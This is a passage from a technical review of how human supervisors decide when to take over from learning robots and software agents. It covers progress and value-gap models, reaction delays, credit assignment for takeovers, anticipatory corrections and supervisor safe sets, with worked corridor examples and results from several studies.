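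In the corridor, V* is 1.00 at 4 cells, 0.98 at 3, 0.90 at 2 and 0.70 at 1. Suppose k is 2 and δ is −0.05. When the cart reaches 2 cells, its value has fallen by 0.10 over two steps, so the gate opens. This fall equals the sum of the value gaps at 4 cells (0.02) and 3 cells (0.08). The fall and the sum always match when γ is 1, no reward arrives on the way and each of the robot's actions has only one possible result. The progress model is therefore close to a value-gap model with a memory, like the running total of Zhu and colleagues.

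The value gap measures the loss the next action will cause, while progress measures losses that have already happened. A value-gap supervisor with a threshold of 0.05 takes over at 3 cells, one cell earlier than the progress supervisor. If the cart starts at 1 cell, where going straight is fatal, the progress supervisor has no history to use and doesn't take over. A progress model therefore can't describe a driver who brakes before anything has gone wrong.

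The fitted gate responds to setbacks, such as a dropped object, rather than to stalls, even though Teegavarapu and colleagues describe people as acting when progress stagnates. The best window was 9 steps and the best δ was −0.158, so the gate opens fully only when value has dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps. If V* were exact, a robot 50 steps from success would have to end up about 80 steps away within those nine steps to open it fully. A perfect robot gains at most 0.09 over nine steps and a frozen robot gains 0, both far above −0.158, so the gate treats them alike. V* is a learned and noisy estimate, which may account for some of this mismatch.

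The fitted α is 0.599 and β is 0.377. Neither can be the chance of a takeover at each step in the test data, because people took over at about 8 per cent of steps.

### How well the gate predicts

The researchers then compared three gates on held-out recordings. One was the progress model, one opened when the robot's action was worse than the best action, and one opened at random, as often as people took over. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the gate predicted. The last two columns are calculated from the first two and a takeover rate of 8.4 per cent.

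| Gate | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged per 1,000 | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |
| Action suboptimality | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |

The progress gate catches more takeovers than the suboptimality gate and raises fewer alarms. But it still misses 33 of the 84 takeovers, and most of its alarms are false. People take over at 17.5 per cent of the steps it flags and 4.6 per cent of the steps it doesn't. The suboptimality gate is weaker but still has some predictive value, with takeovers at 11.4 per cent of flagged steps and 6.9 per cent of unflagged ones.

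Low precision doesn't necessarily mean the theory is wrong. Suppose every takeover is a response to a setback that stays in view for six steps, and the person acts on one of the six. A gate that opens for all six steps would identify the cause correctly but have a precision of only one in six, because it doesn't predict the exact tenth of a second when the person will act.

The result is a bigger problem for learners that treat a lack of intervention as approval. People let 239 of the 290 flagged steps pass, so if the progress model is right about what bothers them, they usually didn't intervene when something bothered them. A learner that counts those steps as good enough will learn to treat setbacks as acceptable.

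The comparison may also have been unfair. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the recordings they used for tuning and those they used for testing as held out, but they don't say that the two sets were separate. If the sets overlapped, the progress gate had two parameters tuned on data that was also used to test it.

### Ranking six algorithms

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether simulated supervisors lead researchers to the right conclusions, since a simulation that does so doesn't need to match people step by step. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two of the tasks, making 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rate. The six included HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, RLIF, which penalises the steps before a takeover, and Q-OIL, the researchers' own method, which gives the robot a bonus for the supervisor's actions. They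 then repeated the exercise with simulated supervisors that differed only in their gate. The simulated corrections always came from a half-trained policy that succeeded 50 to 70 per cent of the time, to imitate people's imperfect corrections.

The progress gate put all six algorithms in the same order as the real supervisors did, giving a Spearman's rank correlation of 1.0. This correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For six items it is 1 − D/35, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Swapping two neighbouring items in one of two identical rankings lowers it to 0.94, and completely reversing one gives −1.

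The ranking of methods differed under the other gates. HIL-SERL, which adds the takeovers to the robot's training data, did better under random takeovers and worse under the suboptimality gate, which favoured HG-DAgger. A laboratory that tested only with a suboptimality gate might have concluded that imitating corrections works well, then found otherwise with human supervisors.

A random ordering of the six algorithms would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human ranking, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. But it is a single ranking from four people. Two of the algorithms, HIL-SERL and RLIF, learned little within the time allowed, so small differences probably decided their order.

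### What the supervisors had been told

The main reason for caution is that Teegavarapu and colleagues trained participants to step in when the robot's behaviour looked unsuccessful or the robot was making too little progress. People who follow that instruction will take over when progress is poor.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, whose protocol has operators step in when the robot reaches a state it can't recover from or settles into a habit that it would take a long time to escape unaided. Otherwise they let it explore, because the robot learned faster that way. So the protocol asks people to ignore isolated bad actions. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set out to automate these takeovers, and the first situation it lists as requiring one is an arm whose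 movements shrink until it oscillates around one spot.

Some protocols give even more detailed rules for when to hold back. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator controls the robot completely for the first three to five attempts. In later attempts, if the robot goes badly astray, the operator does nothing and lets the attempt run out of time. If it goes astray twice in the same place, the operator takes over on the next attempt at the point where the deviation begins. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. In this laboratory's logs, an operator who does nothing during a serious mistake is therefore following the rules, and the timing of a takeover depends on earlier attempts.

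The Q-OIL recordings show that people supervising robots under this kind of protocol respond to progress. This is useful because many laboratories use such protocols, but the same people might behave differently in a car or a warehouse.

The supervisors also didn't have V*, which has to come from a policy that has already mastered the task. They could only watch the arm and the peg. Their corrections suggest that they judged progress differently. In 30 per cent of the stretches that people controlled, the robot ended further from success by V* than it began, and in 83 per cent it advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have. Presumably people weren't trying to move the robot away from success. A gate based on whatever they were watching might predict takeovers better than this one, and a learner could also use it on tasks that nobody has solved yet.

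### Agents on the web and in code

People who supervise software agents usually get no protocol for when to take over, and they report doing so both after single bad actions and when progress stalls. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks in a browser with the help of an AI agent. Some takeovers followed a single wrong step, such as choosing a location filter before the product search was finished. Others broke a loop in which the agent kept repeating a useless action. People also took over when something the agent did made them realise what they wanted, such as a particular brand of toothpaste.

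The researchers trained language models to predict takeovers from the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action. Their best model scored 0.30 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a test set with about 37 takeovers. Predicting a takeover at every step would have scored 0.26. The progress gate scored 0.27, compared with 0.15 for predicting a takeover at every step. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but takeovers seem hard to predict even for a model given nearly everything the person saw.

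Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people in less detail. It used an AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, a programming agent, by reason. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 per cent, the person had enough help to go on alone, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. An interruption is not quite a takeover, but neither a value gap nor stalled progress would explain that last group.

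### The timing of corrections

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* provides the largest set of robot data without such a protocol, covering 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. In the study, 120 people each watched a real robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push the arm to correct it whenever they saw fit. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the arm followed planned paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or missed the holes entirely, and everyone received the full bonus.

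The researchers described each path by seven features that changed over time:

- how closely the arm's direction matched that of a smooth, natural movement to the goal
- how far the arm was from where such a movement would have put it
- how closely its direction matched a straight line to the goal
- how steady its direction was from one moment to the next
- how clearly the motion revealed its goal
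- how far the arm was from the goal
- how efficient the path was, measured by total length

The last feature represents the Boltzmann model, the usual assumption that people become exponentially more likely to correct a robot as its behaviour gets worse. A neural network that reads sequences estimated the chance that a correction had happened by each moment. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on the efficiency feature alone.

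Across 200 random splits of the data, the network with all seven features predicted corrections better, especially when the data included late corrections. It also came closer to the true number of corrections. Removing features one at a time never made a drastic difference. Removing efficiency worsened predictions for corrections in the later part of the movement, and removing the straight-line feature worsened them around 80 to 90 per cent of the way through. Removing the distance to the goal improved predictions.

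That last result doesn't really test the progress model, though it seems to count against it. Distance at a given moment doesn't show whether the arm is making progress, and an arm that follows a smooth planned path to the wrong hole never stalls. The study is better evidence that people notice more than efficiency.

The researchers conclude that the decision to correct depends on the path so far, but their evidence for memory is limited because both of their networks received the entire sequence. A test of memory would need a third network that receives only the present moment. The input also included the part of the planned path that came after the correction, which the person never saw.

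Timing also helped the researchers to work out which hole a person had in mind. They used Bayes' rule, calculating how likely a correction would be at that moment under each possible goal. For example, the arm might be heading for the red hole when the model gives a 2 per cent chance of a correction if the person wants red and a 10 per cent chance if they want blue. A correction at that moment favours blue by 5 to 1, before the person has moved the arm.

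For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the movement, combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed gave better estimates than either kind of information alone. When the data included the latest corrections, adding timing made the estimates worse, because by then people were grabbing the arm close to the hole they wanted. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually let go right at the goal.

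*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, with 60 participants, shows that people also respond to how a robot has performed over previous attempts. Half of the participants supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts without correction, and half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25 per cent. When the robot's motion was efficient or clearly showed its goal, people corrected the better robot after about 13.5 seconds on average and the worse one after 14.3 to 14.8 seconds, contrary to the researchers' expectation. People supervising the better robot missed fewer of its failures (2.8 per cent, against 11.3 per cent for the worse robot) but interrupted more of the attempts that would have succeeded (9.8 per cent, against 2.0 per cent).

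The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually does well, and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, whether a person corrects the same movement can depend on the robot's earlier attempts, which a nine-step window won't capture.

### When parents take over from children

None of this explains why lack of progress should matter to a supervisor. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a parent watching a child struggle with a task. In its model, the child has a fixed probability p of succeeding each second. The parent doesn't know p and lowers their estimate of it after every failure. Each second of waiting carries a penalty, but the reward is larger if the child succeeds alone than if the parent takes over, because the child also learns something.

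The cart can replace the child in this example. Suppose it has stopped at 4 cells and has probability p of turning by itself each second. The supervisor starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one success and one failure, so they estimate p as 1/2. The estimate falls to 1/3 after one failure (a second without a turn) and 1/4 after two. Each second of waiting carries a penalty of 0.02, and a turn the cart makes by itself is worth 0.2 more than one the supervisor makes. Waiting another second is worthwhile if the estimate times 0.2 is at least 0.02, which requires an estimate of at least 0.1. The estimate is exactly 0.1 after eight failures, so the supervisor takes over after the ninth. The supervisor doesn't need to plan further ahead because the estimate only falls. A supervisor in a hurry, with a penalty of 0.04 a second, takes over after four failures. With the original penalty,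 a supervisor whose starting belief is equivalent to four successes and one failure takes over after 36.

The cart stays in the same place doing the same thing the whole time, so a memoryless gate would have to give the same chance of a takeover in the first second as in the ninth.

Shachnai and colleagues tested the model on 60 parents in a children's museum. Their children, aged four and five, had to put on hockey clothes they had never worn. The task had 11 parts, such as fastening the strap of a shin guard. Twenty other children had done it alone beforehand, and their times measured how hard each part was. Half of the parents read a note saying that dressing teaches children useful skills, and the other half read that it would help them enjoy the museum. Afterwards, parents rated how capable their child was of getting dressed.

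Parents took over more on the harder parts, when they rated their child as less capable, and when the note hadn't mentioned learning. Difficulty had a clear effect on parents who thought their child unskilled, but no detectable effect on those who thought their child very skilled. The model reproduced this pattern with two fitted parameters. Versions that left out either the parents' beliefs or the difference in difficulty did not.

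The experiment tested the beginning of the model more than the middle, because the researchers recorded which parts the parents took over but not how many failed attempts they watched first. The data therefore don't show that parents revise their estimate second by second. The ratings also came after the dressing, so fastening all six straps might well have lowered a parent's opinion of the child's abilities. The study does support the idea that a takeover depends on what the supervisor believes about the learner and wants the learner to gain, neither of which appears in a log of states and actions.

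### Putting the history into the state

A gate with a memory becomes memoryless if the state includes what the supervisor remembers. This means adding to the state the situation k steps ago for the progress model, and the number of failures so far for the parents. The proofs of Pronovost and colleagues, which need a memoryless gate, then apply again, but the learner has a larger state to learn about.

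It is hard to know how much history a model should include. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave their networks the previous three states, while a window of nine steps fitted the Q-OIL recordings best. Neither window would cover a robot's reputation over 64 attempts. A longer window also makes it harder to trace a takeover to its cause, because the mistake could be at any step in the window.

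## Early and late takeovers, and which moments get the blame

A supervisor may also take over before the robot makes a mistake. For example, they may expect a collision when a robot arm swings towards a glass. This is an anticipatory takeover, while a reactive takeover responds to an error the supervisor has already seen. The same person can do both in one session. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator supervised a robot hand and pressed a pedal when the robot was about to leave its permitted workspace, which the operator had to predict. The operator also pressed it when the hand had dropped the object or visibly lost its grip.

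An algorithm that learns from the timing of takeovers has to mark some of the machine's steps as bad. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment, the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. The log looks the same whether the takeover was reactive, with the bad steps somewhere before it, or anticipatory, in which case the bad steps may never have happened.

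### One supervisor with three reaction times

The corridor supervisor with a threshold of 0.05 objects to going straight at 3 cells. Luo and colleagues give a penalty of −1 to the step before a takeover, and the table shows where that penalty lands if the supervisor needs no time, one step or two steps to act.

| Reaction delay | Takeover at | Chance that the supervisor's turn succeeds | Step blamed | Value gap of that step |
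|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cells | 0.98 | 4 to 3 | 0.02 |
| One step | 2 cells | 0.90 | 3 to 2 | 0.08 |
| Two steps | 1 cell | 0.70 | 2 to 1 | 0.20 |

The rule penalizes the move that the supervisor objected to only in the middle row, where the supervisor acts one step late. A supervisor who reacts instantly replaces the bad move before the cart makes it, so the penalty falls on the harmless move before it. With a two-step delay, the penalty falls on a later move, which was worse but didn't prompt the takeover.

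Pronovost and colleagues use a slightly different convention, in which the simulated supervisor presses the emergency stop after the machine has carried out an action, and that action gets the penalty. The penalty therefore correctly falls on going straight at 3 cells if the stop is instant, but on the move over the edge if the stop comes two steps late.

### What value propagation repairs

A system can still learn the right behavior from a penalty on the wrong step, because in reinforcement learning the Q value of a step includes later rewards and penalties, discounted by γ. Suppose γ is 0.9, turning carries no penalty, and the supervisor is two steps late. For a cart that always goes straight, the move at 2 cells has a Q value of −1, the move at 3 has −0.9 and the move at 4 has −0.81. The cart at first learns that all three moves are bad, including the one at 3.

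This changes once the cart begins to turn by itself. Suppose it goes straight at 3 cells and turns at 2, while the supervisor is still reaching for the wheel. The supervisor would probably stop reaching. Turning at 2 then brings no penalty, so neither does arriving there, and the penalties on the earlier moves disappear. The cart can settle on turning at 2, before the supervisor has time to take over, and succeed 90 per cent of the time, although the supervisor objects to going straight at 3.

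Once the machine does something they object to, the simulated supervisors of Pronovost and colleagues stop it a fixed number of steps later, whatever it does in the meantime, or on the last step if the run ends sooner. If the corridor's supervisor behaves like this, they take over just after the cart turns at 2 cells, and the turn gets the penalty. Both moves at 2 cells are now worth −1. Propagation carries the blame back to its cause, going straight at 3 cells, which is now worth −0.9. Turning there is worth 0, so the cart learns to turn by 3 cells.

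Even this repair works only because the cart can't reach a distance of 2 cells without making the bad move at 3. If some runs start at 2 cells, turning there isn't a mistake in those runs but is penalized in the others. A learner that sees only the current cell averages the two cases.

Propagation also can't move blame forwards. When the instant supervisor penalizes the move from 4 to 3, the penalty isn't passed on to going straight at 3, because the cart never made that move and the log has no outcome for it. The log includes the supervisor's own turn at 3, without a penalty, but no evidence that going straight there is worse. Learning to turn at 4 instead does no harm in this corridor, but a cart that had to pick up a parcel at 3 cells would learn to leave it behind.

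### Dropping steps and copying corrections

Ignoring the robot's actions just before a takeover, instead of penalising them, limits the damage when the blame is misplaced. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a robot arm works under supervision and retrains on its own logs using weighted behaviour cloning. Sirius gives zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because the operator took about 2 seconds to react, which is roughly 15 actions. It also raises the weight of the corrections until they make up half of the training data.

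Sirius extends Intervention Weighted Regression, which Mandlekar and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the older method also gives corrections more weight, but it treats all other steps as a single class. Suppose a log has 1,000 steps: 100 from complete human demonstrations, 80 corrections, 60 suspect robot steps just before takeovers and 760 other robot steps. Both methods give the corrections 50 per cent of the total training weight. Sirius keeps the demonstrations at 10 per cent, gives the suspect steps no weight and gives the other robot steps the remaining 40 per cent. The older method reduces the weight of everything except the corrections in proportion, so the demonstrations get 5.4 per cent and the suspect steps get 3.3 per cent.

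Sirius succeeded more often than Intervention Weighted Regression on all four tasks, two simulated and two real. In simulation, its performance fell when the researchers treated the steps before takeovers like any other robot steps. They also tried an algorithm that learns values from rewards, with +0.25 for corrections, −0.25 for the steps before takeovers and +1 for success, and it did worse on the same data. That may be weak evidence about penalties in general, because the operator rescued every run and values are hard to learn from data that contains only successes.

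If the supervisor acted early, a window of 15 steps discards 15 good actions. This wastes data, whereas penalising those actions would teach the robot to avoid them. A window that is too short is worse than one that is too long, because the robot then copies part of the mistake. The right length depends on the supervisor, and Liu and colleagues had only one operator per task. Luo and colleagues' physical robot acted ten times a second, so with a supervisor as slow as this one, the penalised step would come about 20 steps after the mistake.

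Neither weighting method compensates for corrections that come too late. If the supervisor always takes over at 1 cell, the cart learns to turn at 1 cell too, and that turn succeeds only 70 per cent of the time.

### Blame at the first step of a takeover

In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car with a human mentor and penalized it only at the first step of each takeover, reasoning that a specific action by the car had triggered the takeover. The penalty falls on the action the car proposed at that step, which is logged alongside the mentor's action. In the corridor, an instant takeover would therefore put the penalty on going straight at 3 cells, which is the right move. The method assumes that the mentor has no delay.

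The size of the cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the car's action and the mentor's, each treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The cost is therefore 0 when the car brakes gently and the mentor brakes hard, both with the wheel straight. The formula can miss late braking, which is a plausible reason to take over.

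The car also learns from the rest of each takeover. At every step under the mentor's control, the algorithm raises the value of the mentor's action and lowers the value of the action the car would have taken.

### Preferences about states the machine never reached

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, designed a rule for anticipatory takeovers. Their driving simulator draws the car's predicted path for the next ten steps, about one second, and the supervisor takes over if the path ends in a crash or off the road. The algorithm records that the supervisor preferred their own action to the car's at the current state, and copies that preference to each of the next L predicted states. Training makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to the car's in all these states.

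In the corridor, an anticipatory supervisor might take over 4 cells from the edge after seeing that the cart's predicted path goes over it. With L at 3, the cart learns to prefer turning at 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells, although it has only been at 4 of these distances. All four preferences are correct because turning is always the better move. On a road, however, the best correction often changes with distance. Easing off the accelerator may be enough 50 metres from an obstacle but useless at 5.

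Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses this trade-off. The learned policy's performance falls short of the supervisor's by at most the order of √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist. Here ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how much the copied preferences differ from those the supervisor would have had in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the car visits when driving alone. A longer L covers more of the states the car visits, which lowers δ_dist, but it also applies the correction further from where it was made, which raises δ_pref. In their driving simulator, success rates rose as L increased to 4 and eventually fell at larger values.

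In tests with a program as supervisor, a car that imitated the supervisor only at the actual takeovers succeeded in 42 per cent of test drives after 10,000 steps. The success rate was 36 per cent when the car imitated the copied corrections in the predicted states, and 81 per cent when it imitated the actual corrections and learned preferences in the predicted states. So an early correction seems to be a poor action to copy one step later but still a useful sign of which of two actions is better.

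With a real person supervising, the method reached 76 per cent success after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46 per cent. Expert Intervention Learning, a version of Spencer and colleagues' approach that labels the last steps before a takeover as bad, reached 1 per cent. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute that gap to timing alone, but a rule that looks for the mistake in the steps before a takeover would probably work poorly when supervisors take over because they expect a mistake.

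### Spreading the blame over a range of delays

Another approach spreads credit or blame over several steps. It comes from TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative feedback without taking control. People take time to respond, so TAMER models the delay with a probability distribution. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to research on response times in visual search tasks. Each step's credit is the probability that the person was responding to it. To calculate this, TAMER measures how long before the feedback the step started and ended, then takes the area under the delay distribution between those two times.

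*Deep TAMER* (2017) used two such distributions to train agents on the video game Bowling. One is uniform between 0.28 and 4 seconds. The other is a gamma distribution, which peaks early and has a long tail, and its parameters of 2.0 and 0.28 correspond to an average delay of 0.56 seconds. Applied to the corridor, with a cart that covers one cell per second and a takeover on reaching 1 cell, they divide the blame like this:

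| Step | Uniform | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 27% | 0.6% |
| 3 to 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 2 to 1 | 19% | 87% |

If the supervisor was two steps late, the step at fault is the one from 3 to 2. The uniform distribution gives it no more blame than the harmless step before it, and the gamma distribution puts most of the blame on the step after it. (The uniform column adds up to less than 100 because some of the blame falls before the run began.) *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers often choose the uniform distribution and that the best choice is still largely unexplored. Both distributions give zero probability to a negative delay, so they can describe a supervisor who reacts late but not one who takes over because they predict a problem.

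The table below applies the main rules to two corridor logs, one from a supervisor who reacts instantly and one from a supervisor who reacts two steps late. To make the rules comparable, the table uses a one-step window for Liu and colleagues' rule and sets L to 2.

| Rule | When the supervisor is assumed to act | Log with takeover at 3 cells | Log with takeover at 1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | One step after the mistake | Penalises straight at 4 | Penalises straight at 2 |
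| Liu and colleagues | Within a fixed window after it | Ignores straight at 4, copies the turn at 3 | Copies straight at 4 and 3, and the turn at 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | At the mistake | Penalises straight at 3 | Penalises straight at 1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Up to L steps before it | Prefers turning at 3, 2 and 1 | Prefers turning at 1 |

With the instant supervisor, Cai and colleagues' rule gives the most useful lesson because it covers cells the cart never reached. With the late supervisor, none of the rules directly marks going straight at 3 as a mistake.

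### Experiments that vary the timing

Pronovost and colleagues tested late stops by making a simulated supervisor press the emergency stop a fixed number of steps after the machine's value gap passed a threshold. They compared learning from the penalties alone, as Luo and colleagues do, with their own method, which also keeps the policy close to its prior policy.

| Delay in steps | Success with penalties alone | Success with the prior policy as well |
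|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The results with penalties alone are noisy, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 16 to 27 points either side for delays of up to 20 steps, so the apparent recovery after 8 steps may be chance. The collapse at 32 steps is clear. It may be partly due to the rule that a stop still pending when a run ends is assigned to the last step, which means a machine that made a mistake and then finished the task well would be penalised for finishing.

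The delay does little harm to the other method, presumably because the prior policy already contains much of the task, so the misplaced penalties have less effect on what it learns. The supervisor in this test only stopped the run, so the results don't show how much good corrections would have made up for the delay. Pronovost and colleagues tested later stops but not earlier ones.

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested both earlier and later takeovers in *TimelyDAgger* (2026). Their method is robot-gated, meaning the system decides when to hand over control, so the results show how timing affects what the robot learns, not when people choose to take over. The robot first learns a task under one set of conditions and then has to do it under another, such as with an object lying at a different angle. After each takeover, an expert program finishes the run, and its actions become training data. The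 researchers kept the number of expert actions the same and changed only the step at which the expert took over.

In a task with a drawer, the changed conditions affected only the grasp, which comes after opening the drawer. The retrained robot succeeded 42 per cent of the time when the expert had taken over immediately, and 78 per cent when the expert had taken over at step 80. The early takeovers used expert actions on opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

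Taking over too late also wastes the expert's effort, because the recording then begins after the behaviour the robot needed to learn. Zhao and colleagues simulated a human supervisor with a rule that took over once a failure had been triggered. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model, the robot learned less from these takeovers than from complete demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. On a real robot that had to plug in a cable, takeovers timed by a person worked better than complete demonstrations. Real supervisors may take over earlier than the rule did.

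Zhao and colleagues' method uses the expert's first few actions after a takeover to adjust the alarm threshold at which the robot asks for help in later runs. The takeover probably came too late if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, and too early if the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert. Both checks need only the log and a copy of the robot's policy, so a researcher could also apply them to human takeovers before deciding which moments to blame. Neither check is conclusive. For example, a corridor supervisor who turns at 3 cells neither reverses the cart nor agrees with it, whether they acted on a forecast or reacted to the cart's move from 4 cells.

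Yin and colleagues kept the timing rule fixed and changed how the robot used it. They trained a network to predict, from the current situation and action, whether the operator would be in control at the next step. The robot's policy then avoided actions with a high predicted chance of a takeover. They kept this prediction out of the estimates of future reward because, they argue, it reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger, and value propagation would spread the influence of those habits to earlier states. Luo and colleagues instead rely on propagation to carry the signal back.

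On five tasks with a real robot hand, their method succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of attempts, 17 to 27 percentage points above the best alternative on each task. On the drawer task, the operator ended up controlling 1.8 per cent of recent steps, compared with 11.3 per cent under the same kind of learning without the predictive model. When the researchers kept the model but stopped the policy from using the takeover prediction, takeovers declined more slowly. Each result comes from one training run per method, with 20 or 30 test attempts and one operator who knew which method was running.

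This method labels each step by whether the pedal is down, so the label covers the whole rescue and not just its start. While the operator steers the robot out of trouble, the operator's own actions also lead to steps under human control, and the network learns to associate those actions with takeovers. Huang and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only the first step of a takeover, but their rule then relies on a single moment.

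### The accident that didn't happen

A successful early takeover prevents the failure that would have justified it. Suppose a supervisor takes over at 4 cells every time and turns the cart. Each takeover gained 0.02 if the cart would have turned by itself at 3 cells, and 1.00 if it would have driven over the edge. The log is identical in both cases, so recording more takeovers at 4 cells won't show which one is true.

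Early takeovers also determine which situations the machine learns about. Cai and colleagues point out that training a policy on early corrections gives it little data on risky states, yet it may reach them when it drives alone. A cart whose supervisor always takes over at 4 cells has no data about 2 cells, where it could end up if its wheels slip.

Cai and colleagues' simulator shows a predicted path in place of the missing outcome, so the accuracy of the preferences depends on the forecast. The forecast repeats the car's current action for the whole second. At the start of a bend, it can show the car leaving the road even though the car would have begun to steer a moment later. A supervisor who trusts the forecast will take over, and the algorithm will record preferences about a path the car would not have taken. Errors in the predicted positions seem to matter less, since the method still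 beat the others in the driving simulator when the researchers added random noise a quarter the size of the predicted state.

A policy trained to avoid predicted takeovers, like the one Yin and colleagues trained, can also preserve an operator's mistake. If the operator takes over in a safe state, the robot learns to avoid that state and gathers no new evidence about whether it was dangerous. Their operator had instructions not to make pre-emptive corrections, which limits the problem in their data, but they expect the predictor to need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator.

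Withholding help is the direct way to get the missing evidence. In Lin, Deng and colleagues' *UniIntervene++* (2026), a program decides when to assist a robot arm that is still learning, and periodically leaves it unassisted for a stretch of steps. The arm passes if it advances far enough along the path of a demonstration without straying from it. The unassisted stretches get longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure. A person can still interrupt, so the dangerous cases still have the least evidence.

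A supervisor loses less by withholding help when the cart is far from the drop. In the corridor, if the supervisor waits to see whether the cart turns and it doesn't, waiting from 4 cells away to 3 loses 0.02, while waiting until it is 1 cell away loses 0.30.

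## Safety margins and risk aversion: why supervisors step in before they must

Supervisors often take over while the machine could still avoid the danger on its own. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018), people watched simulated robots drive towards obstacles and indicated where they would step in. At 397 of the 440 points they chose, the robot still had time to turn away. An early takeover may reflect deliberate caution, a low opinion of the robot or a strong dislike of crashes, and a learner that copies it will behave differently depending on which of these explanations its model uses.

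### The safe set in the supervisor's mind

Control engineers call a state safe if the machine can avoid every obstacle from then on, even under worst-case disturbances such as wind. For each state x, they compute V(x), the closest the machine would come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible to avoid one. (This V measures distance, not expected reward.) V is positive inside the set of safe states, zero at its edge and negative outside.

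In the model of McPherson and colleagues, supervisors have their own idea of how the machine moves, which may be wrong, and so their own version of the function, V_S. They take over when

V_S(x) = μ + w,

where μ is the safety margin and w is a random error, drawn afresh for each judgement from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A supervisor with μ = 0, no random error and a correct idea of the machine would act at the last possible moment.

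A supervisor may take over early to keep a safety margin or because they underestimate how sharply the robot can turn, and a single takeover may not show which. The robots in the study drove at 3 units a second and could turn by at most 1 radian a second, so their tightest circle had a radius of 3. Suppose one heads for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1. If it turns as hard as it can at distance d from the centre, it clears the obstacle by √(d² + 3²) − 3 − 1. This is zero at d = 2.65, the last moment to turn. A supervisor who takes over at d = 3 leaves a clearance of 0.24. They may want that margin and know how sharply the robot can turn, or they may want no margin and believe that it turns at only 0.75 radians a second. In the second case, they would think its tightest circle has a radius of 4 and expect a clearance of √(3² + 4²) − 4 − 1 = 0.

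A second takeover can separate the two explanations. If the robot is aiming half a unit to one side of the obstacle's centre, the supervisor who keeps a safety margin takes over 2.40 units before the centre, measured along the direction of travel, while the supervisor with the low opinion of the robot waits until 2.18 units before it.

The fitting method takes one candidate turning rate at a time, computes V at every takeover point, and estimates μ as the average of these values and σ² as their variance. It then picks the turning rate that makes the data most likely, which is always the one with the smallest variance. For takeovers at 3.00 and 2.40, a rate of 1 gives the values 0.24 and 0.24, while a rate of 0.75 gives 0.00 and 0.10, so the method picks 1. It therefore attributes to supervisors whatever belief makes them look most consistent. A weakness is that the variance will also be small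 for any turning rate at which V hardly changes from place to place, so the method may pick a rate that no supervisor believes in.

### Testing the model on a team of robots

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29, who drove a robot by keyboard for a minute and then marked where they would step in. The researchers excluded anyone whose fitted safe set was larger than the true one, which left 11 people with 40 takeover points each. Excluding the least cautious supervisors probably made the share of early takeovers a little higher than it would be in an unselected group.

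The participants then supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. Each robot had a 20 per cent chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and the supervisor had to remove the obstacle before the robot hit it. Supervisors lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash. Robots that detected an obstacle turned away at the edge of a safe set, which differed between teams. The standard team used the true safe set, the learned team used the set fitted to that participant, and the conservative team treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

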